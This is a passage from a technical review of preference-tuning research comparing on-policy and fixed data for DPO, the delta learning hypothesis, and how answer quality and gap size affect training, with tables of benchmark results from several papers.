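An example shows how quickly this works. Suppose C equals that upper limit, the starting distance is 3, and the batch size is chosen so that the rule becomes (next r)² = C/100.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage number C | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
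| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

After the fourth round, coverage is nearly perfect and label noise sets the limit. If all five batches came from the starting policy, the final distance would be about 0.90, and reaching 0.11 that way would take about 315 batches. These figures are only illustrative, since the theorem contains large constants, but they show why the advantage can be so large.

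The proof relies on strong assumptions. Raters must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the labels must reflect the true preferences in every round. An answer's score must be a weighted sum of known features, and the family of policies under study must include the best policy. The first batch must also be larger than a threshold that grows with C. If the starting policy almost never gives a good answer, the required first batch may be too large to collect, in which case the improvement never starts.

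The theorem's bound for fixed data concerns answers from the starting policy, so it doesn't show that a fixed dataset is always poor. Kim and colleagues note that if another model wrote the answers, that model's coverage matters instead, and it could be much better. They also design a fixed set of answers that varies as much as possible on every feature. When half of the data comes from this set and half from the current policy, two rounds are enough, however poor the starting policy's coverage was.

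Their experiments used two plain samples per prompt, rated by a reward model, so their pairs are the closest here to true frontier pairs. For summaries of online posts, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model improved through five rounds of fresh answers. A copy that made five passes over the first round's pairs stopped improving early and then got worse. For general chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three passes over fixed data raised its score to 41.3%, while three fresh rounds raised it to 45.4%. These results show that ordinary samples can work without being selected for a wide gap, but they don't test the theorem's main claim, which concerns the number of labels. In the summarization experiment, the fresh run had five times as many labelled pairs as the fixed one.

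### When judging is easier than writing

Better coverage can't fully explain Tajwar and colleagues' results. For their length tasks, they trained a reward model once, on a fixed dataset, and used it to score all the fresh samples. Its scores couldn't contain any information about true quality that wasn't in that dataset, yet fresh samples still helped.

Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, offer an explanation that fits this case, which is that judging answers can be easier to learn than producing them. Checking whether a summary is short and accurate takes a simpler rule than writing one. A few thousand comparisons may be enough for a reward model to learn the simpler rule. DPO has to fit a whole policy to the same comparisons, and many policies order the training pairs correctly without writing well. When the policy instead learns from its own answers, scored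 by the reward model, it only has to search among policies that score well under some simple rule.

The two explanations lead to different advice about labels. If coverage is what matters, developers need new labels on the new answers. If the main obstacle is learning to write, they can keep using a reward model trained on old labels, at least until the policy over-optimizes against it. Anthropic's reward models did fail in that way on the answers of well-trained policies, which suggests that old labels eventually stop being enough. Both effects are probably real, but most of the other experiments here can't separate them. Their labels came from an answer checker or from a reward model trained on other data, so the labels added new information while the policy also practiced on its own answers.

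### Weak policies learn more from other models' answers

The strongest evidence against a general preference for fresh data comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM Alignment?*. They trained five models with DPO in two rounds and tried every order of fresh and fixed data. The fixed data was UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from many different models. The policy generated the fresh data by answering prompts from the same dataset. PairRM, a small model, labelled both kinds, so the labelling standard was the same throughout.

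The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, corrected for length. "Fixed, fresh" means a round of fixed data followed by a round of fresh data.

| Model | Start | Fixed | Fresh | Fixed, fixed | Fixed, fresh | Fresh, fixed | Fresh, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
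| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

In the first round, fresh data improved Llama-3 three times as much as fixed data did (9.5 points against 3.1), but it improved Zephyr less than half as much (5.6 points against 12.7). Zephyr also scored higher after a round of fixed data followed by a round of fresh data (33.3%) than after two rounds of fresh data (19.2%). Meta had already preference-tuned Llama-3, whereas this version of Zephyr had only had supervised fine-tuning.

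The three weakest models did better with fixed data in every comparison, but the differences are small. With 805 prompts, a win rate of around 5% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so many of these comparisons could have come out the other way by chance, which leaves Zephyr as the main evidence for fixed data.

Sun and colleagues explain the results by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy hasn't yet learned what raters like and seldom produces an answer they would rate highly, so it benefits from diverse examples. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it has roughly learned what raters like and benefits more from high-quality answers, including its own.

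To check that diversity and quality matter in themselves, the researchers made another off-policy dataset for Zephyr with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Training on these answers raised the untrained Zephyr's length-corrected win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round of UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 answers added 8.6 points, a second round of UltraFeedback added 3.0, and Zephyr's own fresh answers added 12.5. The advantage of Zephyr's fresh answers over Llama-3's disappears when the win rate is not corrected for length.

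This fits the coverage argument well. A weak policy's own samples rarely include the kind of answer it needs to learn, but a varied dataset from many models does. Once the policy has moved closer to good answers, its own samples cover them better. However, the quality gap within pairs is a possible confounder. Two answers from different models probably differ more in quality than two answers from Llama-3, so UltraFeedback may have helped the untrained Zephyr partly because its pairs were easier. The main results don't include the gaps within the fresh or fixed pairs, so we can't tell from them whether this happened.

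Sun and colleagues also propose a test, which takes little compute, for which stage a policy is in. The test uses two answers from the policy and two from the fixed dataset for each prompt. The preference model compares each of the policy's answers with each of the dataset's, making four comparisons per prompt. If the dataset's answers win more than half of the comparisons across all prompts, the policy is in the injection stage and should train on the dataset. Otherwise, it should train on its own answers.

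At the start, the policy's answers won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr, 35% for Qwen, 23% for Phi-2 and 22% for Pythia. After a round of fixed data, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and fresh data became the better choice, as the test predicted. The test's prediction was correct in 14 of 15 cases, which covered five models with three starting points each. The exception was Zephyr after a round of fresh data, when the policy's answers won 58% of comparisons but fixed data then added 8.5 points and fresh data only 5.5.

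Although the theory is about diversity, the test only measures which source has better answers, so in practice it amounts to training on those answers, which is a sensible default. Most current models would easily beat the answers in an old public dataset such as UltraFeedback, so the test would favor fresh answers. The choice is harder when a much stronger model is available to write the fixed data.

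### Answers from a much stronger model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *InCo-DPO*. They compared pairs from the policy with pairs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a far larger model. For both models, they drew five answers per prompt and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. The pairs therefore had a deliberately wide gap, and the two answers in a pair always came from the same model.

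Although Qwen's answers scored higher, they were slightly less useful to well-trained policies. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemma-2-9B reached 68.4% with its own answers and 65.8% with Qwen's, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.1% and 46.9% respectively. The choice of stronger model also mattered a good deal, as Gemma reached only 57.2% with answers from Athene-70B, another large model. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, much like Sun and colleagues' Zephyr, learned considerably more from Qwen's answers than from its own.

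Wang and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between the quality of the answers and how natural they are for the policy. They measure naturalness by how probable each token is under the policy, on a scale where about 1 means fully typical of its own writing. Gemma's own answers scored 0.91 and Qwen's 0.54. The paper's method, InCo-DPO, aims for both quality and naturalness by having the stronger model write only the first few tokens of each answer and the policy write the rest. A few words can change an answer's direction. In one example, the policy refused to describe a specific event, but after the opening "A few years ago" it gave a detailed account.

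The openings were just 2 to 8 tokens long. For Gemma, they raised the answers' average reward most of the way to Qwen's level, and naturalness hardly fell (from 0.91 to 0.90). Llama-3's reward rose only about a third of the way, and its naturalness fell more, from 1.01 to 0.89. Both policies still had higher win rates than with purely on-policy pairs, rising from 68.4% to 71.9% for Gemma and from 48.1% to 50.6% for Llama-3. Some of this improvement may come from tuning, since Wang and colleagues searched for the best training settings for their own method but used previously recommended settings for the on-policy runs.

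A wider reward gap within pairs did not always help. Wang and colleagues widened it by making the policy's sampling more random, which also made the answers less natural. As the gap grew from 0.0148 to 0.0162, Gemma's win rate rose from 70.9% to 72.4% and then fell to 70.6%. They also found that two InCo-DPO samples per prompt worked about as well as the best and worst of five ordinary samples. Two samples allow only one pair, so better answers seem to have made up for the lack of selection.

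## Preferring a weak model's answer to a weaker one's: the delta learning experiments

A policy can improve by training on pairs in which both answers are worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues first saw this with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many models, in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). They removed all answers from models ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. DPO on the remaining pairs raised the average score on eight standard tests from 57.8 to 59.0 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 63.9 to 64.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one. SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered the scores to 54.0 and 56.1.

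From this they formed the delta learning hypothesis, where "delta" is their word for the gap. It holds that for a given policy there are natural pairs, with a chosen answer better than the rejected one, that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen answer is no better than what the policy can already write, so SFT on it hurts or at best doesn't help.
2. Preference tuning on the pair still lifts the policy above the quality of the chosen answer.

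The idea is that SFT pulls the policy toward the chosen answer, whatever that answer's quality, while DPO moves it along the difference between the two answers. The hypothesis is only that some pairs with a positive gap will help, not that all will, and some of the pairs that Geng and colleagues tried did harm.

### Two controlled tests

In the first test, Geng and colleagues measured an answer's quality by its number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average when a prompt asked for bold sections. The researchers had the model write answers with an exact number of headings and then trained it on about 16,000 examples.

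| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Headings written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with 3 headings made the model write fewer headings, as expected, but DPO on pairs that preferred 3 headings to 2 made it write an average of 81.1. Reversing the pairs had the opposite effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, so the model must have learned the direction of the difference.

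By the test's definition, 81 headings is an enormous success, but the answers were absurd, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The pairs showed that 3 headings are better than 2 but gave no information about when to stop adding them. Most real qualities, such as length or detail, are only good up to a point, so the extrapolation that makes a policy better than its data can also go too far.

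In the second test, the paired answers differed in general quality. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answer the same 50,000 prompts, then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's. Since the 8B model had written the chosen answers itself, they were no better than what it could already produce.

| Training of the 8B model | Average of eight tests |
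|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answer over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, 3B model's answer over its own | 63.2 |

The gain of 0.4 points is small. Seven of the eight scores rose, but half of the total improvement came from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and the score for general reasoning fell by 1.3 points. Training on the same answers with the labels reversed lowered the average by 0.7 points, which makes the result more convincing, but it is still weak evidence that a policy can learn much from the mistakes of a smaller model in the same family.

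### The Tülu 3 recipe and a cheaper substitute

The main experiment replaced the preference data used to train Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the original data was made. For most prompts, the developers had four models, drawn at random from a pool, each write an answer. The pool contained 22 outside models, from a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM to GPT-4o. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers used the answer with the highest mean rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with a lower mean.

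The data for the 8-billion-parameter model contained 271,409 pairs. In 19,444 of them, the developers included an answer from the model being trained. Adding such partly on-policy pairs raised the average score compared with using other models' answers alone, which agrees with the experiments on fresh data. The developers constructed another 19,890 pairs by having GPT-4o loosen one requirement in the prompt and using an answer to the loosened prompt as the rejected answer to the original. These pairs improved instruction-following.

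In two other tests by the developers, using more prompts helped, but forming more pairs from the same answers did not. Training on 383,000 pairs from 64,000 prompts worked about as well as training on one pair per prompt. The choice of judge also mattered little, as policies trained on the labels of five different LLM judges had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3.

Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but dropped the rest of the setup. One small model wrote all the chosen answers, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote all the rejected ones. No judge evaluated the answers. After they removed duplicate prompts, each dataset had 264,806 pairs. The table gives the average score on 11 tests and four of the individual scores. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems.

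| Model | Average | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.5 | 39.6 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 18.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 41.6 | 66.2 | 44.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.5 | 63.1 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 17.8 |
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, before preference tuning | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| after Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| after Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 |
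| after Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| after the original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

The best of the constructed datasets, which preferred Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, matched the original data. The 0.4-point difference comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, and both policies average 66.1 on the other ten tests. Geng and colleagues picked their best run from several settings and five random seeds, and the Tülu 3 developers also picked the best of several seeds, so a difference this small means a tie. The result held for a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its own judged dataset. It also roughly held for SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, which brought Tülu to 62.4. However, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues later found that other policies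 learned less from single-pair data than from judged data (*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, 2026).

Although described as weak, Qwen 2.5 3B had a slightly higher average score than the policy it was teaching, and its MATH score was twice as high. The policy's rise in maths from 31.2 to 42.6 could therefore come partly from training on better solutions. Tests on which the teacher was worse than the policy give better evidence for the second condition. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0 on IFEval, and training on its answers raised the policy's score from 71.3 to 78.6. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was 11 points worse than the policy on average and scored 66.2 on GSM8K, but training on its answers still raised the policy's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 79.8.

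GPT-4o, the judge, also gave the chosen answers in the small models' data a lower average score than those in the original data (3.98 out of 5 against 4.44). The policy can't simply have learned to write longer answers, because the chosen answers were shorter than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777). Geng and colleagues suspect that the small models sometimes repeated text until they reached the length limit. They found that the 3B model's advantage varied by prompt. Sometimes it gave more detail or showed its reasoning, and sometimes it avoided a plain mistake. For example, in a problem about sharing out cupcakes in a class, the 1.5B model left out the teacher and the teacher's aide.

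Dropping the judge saved about $10,000, or roughly 4 cents per pair, and generating the answers took only about 6% of the original computation. These savings are small for a large developer. Having people label the same number of pairs would cost $350,000 to $420,000 at the rates estimated in *Human or Synthetic?*, so replacing them with LLM judges had already saved most of the money. More importantly, the recipe needs no model stronger than the policy, which matters for anyone training a model that is already among the best.

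### How reliable model size is as a label

Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and it chose the 3B model's answer in 80.5% of them. If GPT-4o's labels are correct, always preferring the larger model's answer mislabels about one pair in five. At the start of DPO, these wrong labels offset an equal number of correct ones, leaving a net 61 correct labels in every 100.

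Correcting these supposed errors didn't help. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, against 63.4 with the size rule. Most of the difference again came from AlpacaEval 2. LLM judges tend to prefer long answers, and the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, which the test's length correction penalizes. GPT-4o's labels are also imperfect, and Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human raters only about 65% of the time.

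In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the preference labels against known answers for seven pairs of models, three on GSM8K and four on a task in which the model searches for information. In roughly a fifth of the answer pairs, exactly one answer was correct. Among these, the larger model was correct 84 to 89% of the time in search but only 66 to 67% of the time in maths. Training on each of the seven sets still improved the average scores of both models they trained, Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B. A further set, from two sizes of a search model called ZeroSearch, lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a search test by 1.3 points. The two ZeroSearch models had been trained in different simulated environments, so they may have differed in more than ability.

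The size rule works on average over many pairs but is a poor guide to any single pair. That is enough for training on a large dataset, where errors can cancel out as long as they don't lean in the same direction.

### How wide the gap has to be

To see how the gap affects training, Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of the seven Qwen 2.5 sizes, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model always supplied the chosen answer. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model on the 5-point scale, and each dataset's gap was the difference between its two models' average scores. The researchers then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each dataset with DPO.

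Results improved as the gap widened to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 dataset fell on the same curve, even though its answers came from many models and a judge had ranked them. Pairs that preferred the 1.5B model's answers to the 0.5B model's did worse than their gap would predict, probably because no other pairs took their chosen answers from a model so far below the policy.

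A gap of 0.55 is not extreme, and the pairs of 3B over 1.5B already exceeded it. GPT-4o's judgments matched the order of those pairs 80.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The levelling off therefore seems to start at or below 1.4. In the simple one-weight calculation, a label is most informative at a gap of 2.4, but at 1.4 it still carries about 70% of the maximum information. The experiment and the calculation are thus broadly consistent in showing that models learn little from very close pairs and that widening the gap beyond a moderate size hardly matters.

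The quality of the chosen answer mattered less than one might expect. Geng and colleagues compared the best result for each chosen model across all the models it was paired with. These results improved with the chosen model's strength until it was about as strong as the policy, after which stronger models added little. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model even helped more than SFT on answers from the 72B model, though the comparison is slightly unfair to SFT because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been through thorough SFT on strong answers. Pan and colleagues, however, conclude that the quality of the chosen answer dominates. The 21 datasets can't resolve this disagreement because they all use the same seven models. The rejected answer is usually poor when the gap is wide, and it is always good when a strong chosen model is paired with one only slightly weaker.

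### When both answers are strong

Two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse than it was before training. Both paired chosen answers from the 72B model with rejected answers from a smaller model, 32B in one dataset and 14B in the other. The chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because the training then suppresses good behavior.

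DPO can make a chosen answer less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this effect grows with the similarity between the policy's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers. In their simplest case, with single-word answers, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability shifted from the chosen refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop.

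Neither explanation fits all of the Qwen results. Pairs of 32B over 14B also consist of two strong answers, and their gap is presumably smaller than that of 72B over 14B, yet training on them didn't make the policy worse than it was at the start. Wrong labels can't fully explain the results either. If the size rule labels pairs from such similar models almost at random, one would expect little change rather than harm, as in the test where both answers had 3 headings. Geng and colleagues leave open what, besides its size, makes a gap useful for training.

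The practical lesson is fairly narrow. A developer shouldn't expect a weaker policy to benefit from pairs of answers from two strong models of similar ability, labeled by model size. Frontier pairs are also close in quality, but they differ from these pairs in other ways that could matter a great deal.

The most obvious difference is that the rejected answer in a frontier pair comes from the policy itself, so training suppresses an answer of the policy's usual quality instead of a better one. The policy also gives such an answer a fairly high probability, which should limit the harm that Yan and colleagues attribute to pushing down answers that are already rare. A test in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) supports this, because the probabilities of other answers fell more slowly when the rejected answers had become more likely before DPO began.

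The labeling method also differs. The size rule doesn't use the content of the two answers, and it is least reliable when the models are close. For a frontier pair, a person, a judge or a reward model compares the answers themselves. That label may still be noisy, but it can reflect a real difference between the answers.

However, similarity is a drawback of frontier pairs. Two samples from one policy often share much of their content and wording, and the analysis by Razin and colleagues applies to on-policy pairs too. The danger can't be overwhelming in practice, since Kim and colleagues got steady improvement from samples they didn't select for a wide gap. Settling the question would take a version of the 21-dataset study in which the policy writes every answer and only the gap changes.

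### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved that delta learning works in a much simpler setting. The task is to sort random points into two classes, "yes" and "no", which a flat boundary separates perfectly. A model is a direction in space, and it answers "yes" for every point on one side of the boundary at right angles to that direction. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one:

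accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°.

The model's alignment with the truth, α, is the cosine of this angle. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses at random.

A student with alignment α₀ learns from two teachers. The chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, but both can be worse than the student. Both teachers label each point, and training makes the chosen teacher's label more likely and the rejected teacher's less likely. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel exactly. Where they disagree, the chosen teacher is right more often than not. For example, if the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate and err independently, they disagree on 46% of points, and the chosen teacher is right on 61% of those.

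Averaged over many points, these pushes have a simple form. They move the student along the difference vector, which is the chosen teacher's direction minus the rejected teacher's (both with length 1). This vector always points partly toward the truth, because the chosen teacher has the larger share of the true direction. It also contains the errors of both teachers. Whether the first step helps depends on

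κ = (α_chosen − α_rejected) × (1 − α₀²) − α₀ × overlap.

The first term, the useful signal, grows with the difference between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The overlap measures how closely the errors in the difference vector align with the student's existing errors. Training improves the student at first if κ is positive and amplifies its mistakes if κ is negative.

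Take a student that is 80% accurate, with teachers at 70% and 60%. The angles are 36°, 54° and 72°, so the alignments are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. If the three models' errors have nothing to do with each other, each error gets its own axis:

| | Truth | Student's error | Chosen teacher's error | Rejected teacher's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen teacher | 0.59 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
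| Rejected teacher | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Difference vector | 0.28 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.95 |

The overlap is zero, so κ = 0.28 × (1 − 0.65), or about 0.10, and the student should improve. Training adds a growing multiple of the difference vector to the student:

| Multiple added | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 0.08 | 80.2% |
| 0.16 | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.6% |
| 1 | 71.2% |
| no limit | 57.0% |

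The student briefly becomes better than both teachers and its own starting point, but only by 0.2 points. The small first step turns it toward the truth and adds little error. As training continues, the teachers' errors accumulate, and the student ends up worse than either teacher. The theorem therefore requires early stopping, and it guarantees an improvement at a point well before the peak.

A wider gap between the teachers helps. If the rejected teacher guesses at random, the student's best accuracy is 80.8%, a gain about four times as large. This fits the theorem, in which the guaranteed improvement grows with the square of κ. But if the chosen teacher's error is the same as the student's, the overlap is 0.81 × 0.59 = 0.48, κ falls to about −0.29, and the student gets worse from the first step.

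In this example, κ stays positive as long as the difference vector contains less than 0.20 of the student's error. Geng and colleagues show that this condition is easy to meet in high dimensions, because random directions are almost at right angles to each other. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of 70% and 60% teachers would improve the student. Language models have billions of parameters, but their errors are far from random. Models trained on similar text probably share many misconceptions, so the theorem describes a favorable case.

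The proof also leaves out much of DPO. Its loss updates the model equally strongly throughout training, while DPO makes weaker updates on pairs that the policy already orders correctly. Early stopping should therefore matter less in practice, though Geng and colleagues found that training on part of their dataset usually worked slightly better than training on all of it. An improvement of a fraction of a point is also far smaller than the 6 points that Tülu gained. The proof shows that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student, but something else must explain why language models gain so much.

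### When the larger model is worse

The theorem assumes that the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, which isn't always true for safety. Qwen 2.5 3B resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) less well than the 1.5B model, averaging 57.6 against 71.1 on three tests. After training on pairs that preferred the 3B model's responses to the 1.5B model's, the policy's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that, in terms of jailbreak resistance, these pairs favored the worse responses.

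That can't be the only cause. Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, yet training on that pair lowered the policy's resistance to 82.0, and the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. All these datasets used the same prompts, and Geng and colleagues think the prompts may rarely bring out useful differences in safety. A developer who relies on model size for labels would need separate safety tests to notice either problem.

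## Size of the gap or quality of the better answer: experiments that separate them

The 21 Qwen datasets couldn't fully separate the quality of the chosen answer from the size of the gap. Pan and colleagues built datasets that change one property while holding the other nearly constant. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same policy Geng and colleagues used, but concluded that the gap matters fairly little.

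### What DPO aims for

Pan and colleagues first derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. For one prompt, let w(y) be the share of chosen answers that are y, and l(y) the share of rejected answers that are y. If the chosen and rejected answers in a pair are independent, pairs with A chosen and B rejected have a frequency of w(A)·l(B), and the reverse pairs have a frequency of w(B)·l(A). In the data, the odds that A beats B are therefore w(A)/l(A) divided by w(B)/l(B).

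DPO predicts these odds from the difference between the two implicit rewards, and its loss is lowest when the prediction matches the data. The implicit reward of an answer must then equal log[w(y)/l(y)], up to a constant. Since the implicit reward is also β·log[π(y)/π₀(y)], the best policy is

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × [w(y)/l(y)]^(1/β).

Under this formula, DPO raises the reference model's probabilities for answers that are more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. If the chosen answers are never bad, it doesn't matter whether the rejected ones are bad or terrible, because bad and terrible answers both get a probability of zero. Pan and colleagues also read the formula as a limit on what DPO can achieve, because if β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected answers, the best policy only reproduces the chosen answers.

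However, that limit applies only to this special case. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer half the time, and good answers make up 30% of the chosen set and 20% of the rejected set. The best policy gives a good answer 63% of the time if β is 1, and 99.5% if β is 0.1, the value Pan and colleagues used in training. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but under the formula a policy can become better than its chosen answers, in line with the delta learning hypothesis.

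### Changing one answer at a time

For each prompt, Pan and colleagues collected five answers and had a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, rank them. In one series of datasets, the chosen answer was always the best of the five, and they varied the rejected one. In another, the rejected answer was always the worst, and they varied the chosen one. The table shows the results for 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback. The last column averages scores on GSM8K, IFEval, MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (a test of resistance to common misconceptions).

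| Chosen | Rejected | Mean score of chosen | Mean gap | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best | High | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| Best | Medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | Low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| High | Worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium | Worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
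| Low | Worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

On AlpacaEval, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst added 2.9. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend for the rejected answer, but on these prompts the AlpacaEval score rose slightly each time the rejected answer got worse. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, better chosen answers raised the score from 15.2 to 20.9, and the choice of rejected answer made no clear difference.

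The advantage of better chosen answers is much smaller on the other four tests, where they raised the average by 2.9 points and worse rejected answers raised it by 2.2. Training on pairs of high over worst even beat training on pairs of best over high. Better chosen answers also widened the gap in this experiment, so part of their benefit may come from the wider gap.

### Holding the chosen answers fixed

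To separate the two, Pan and colleagues made four more UltraFeedback datasets, in which the chosen answers were of high or low quality and the gap between chosen and rejected answers was wide or narrow. They made another two by combining the chosen answers from one dataset with the rejected answers from another.

| Chosen answers | Mean score of chosen | Mean gap | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
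| Set A | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| Set A | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| Set B | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| Set B | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| Set C | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| Set D | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

With a similar gap, better chosen answers added 8.7 points (set A against C) or 7.1 points (B against D). Pan and colleagues also compare the wide and narrow gaps at what they call constant chosen quality, and find gains of 4.6 points (A against B) and 3.0 points (C against D). The chosen answers still differed slightly in quality, scoring 0.58 higher in A than in B and 1.44 higher in C than in D. When the chosen answers were identical, a wider gap added only 1.4 points for set A and 0.8 for set B. Gains this small could be chance, because a win rate near 30% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points in a single run.

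The two tables together contain 13 datasets with eight levels of chosen quality. On AlpacaEval, every dataset with a higher mean chosen score beat every dataset with a lower one, whatever the gap between chosen and rejected answers. This strongly supports Pan and colleagues' main claim, at least on this test.

Quality here means the score from one reward model, which may favor the same kinds of answers as AlpacaEval's LLM judge. Pan and colleagues defend the choice by showing that, on 10,000 prompts where the reward model and an LLM judge disagreed, training on the reward model's rankings gave better policies than training on the judge's. This shows that the scores are useful for training, but not that people would rank the answers the same way.

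The experiment also provides little evidence about truly close pairs. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, the better answer would win about 79% of comparisons even at the narrowest mean gap, 1.34. Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap stopped helping near this point. Pan and colleagues may have found a small effect because nearly all their gaps were already wide enough.

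When the gap is zero, good chosen answers seem to help little. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two policies with DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose two answers had identical ratings. For Llama-3-8B, pairs of good answers gave an AlpacaEval score of 2.7 and pairs of bad answers 2.9, both below the model's score of 3.7 before training. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 4.2 and 3.3. These scores are low partly because the researchers used a newer judge, GPT-4.1. The formula predicts this result, because if the chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution, their ratio is 1 everywhere and the policy has nothing to learn.

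### Pairs with one on-policy answer

Pan and colleagues also mixed some of the policy's own answers into the data. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the starting policy wrote eight answers, and the reward model picked the best. They paired this answer with the existing chosen answer, labeling the higher-scoring one as chosen and the other as rejected.

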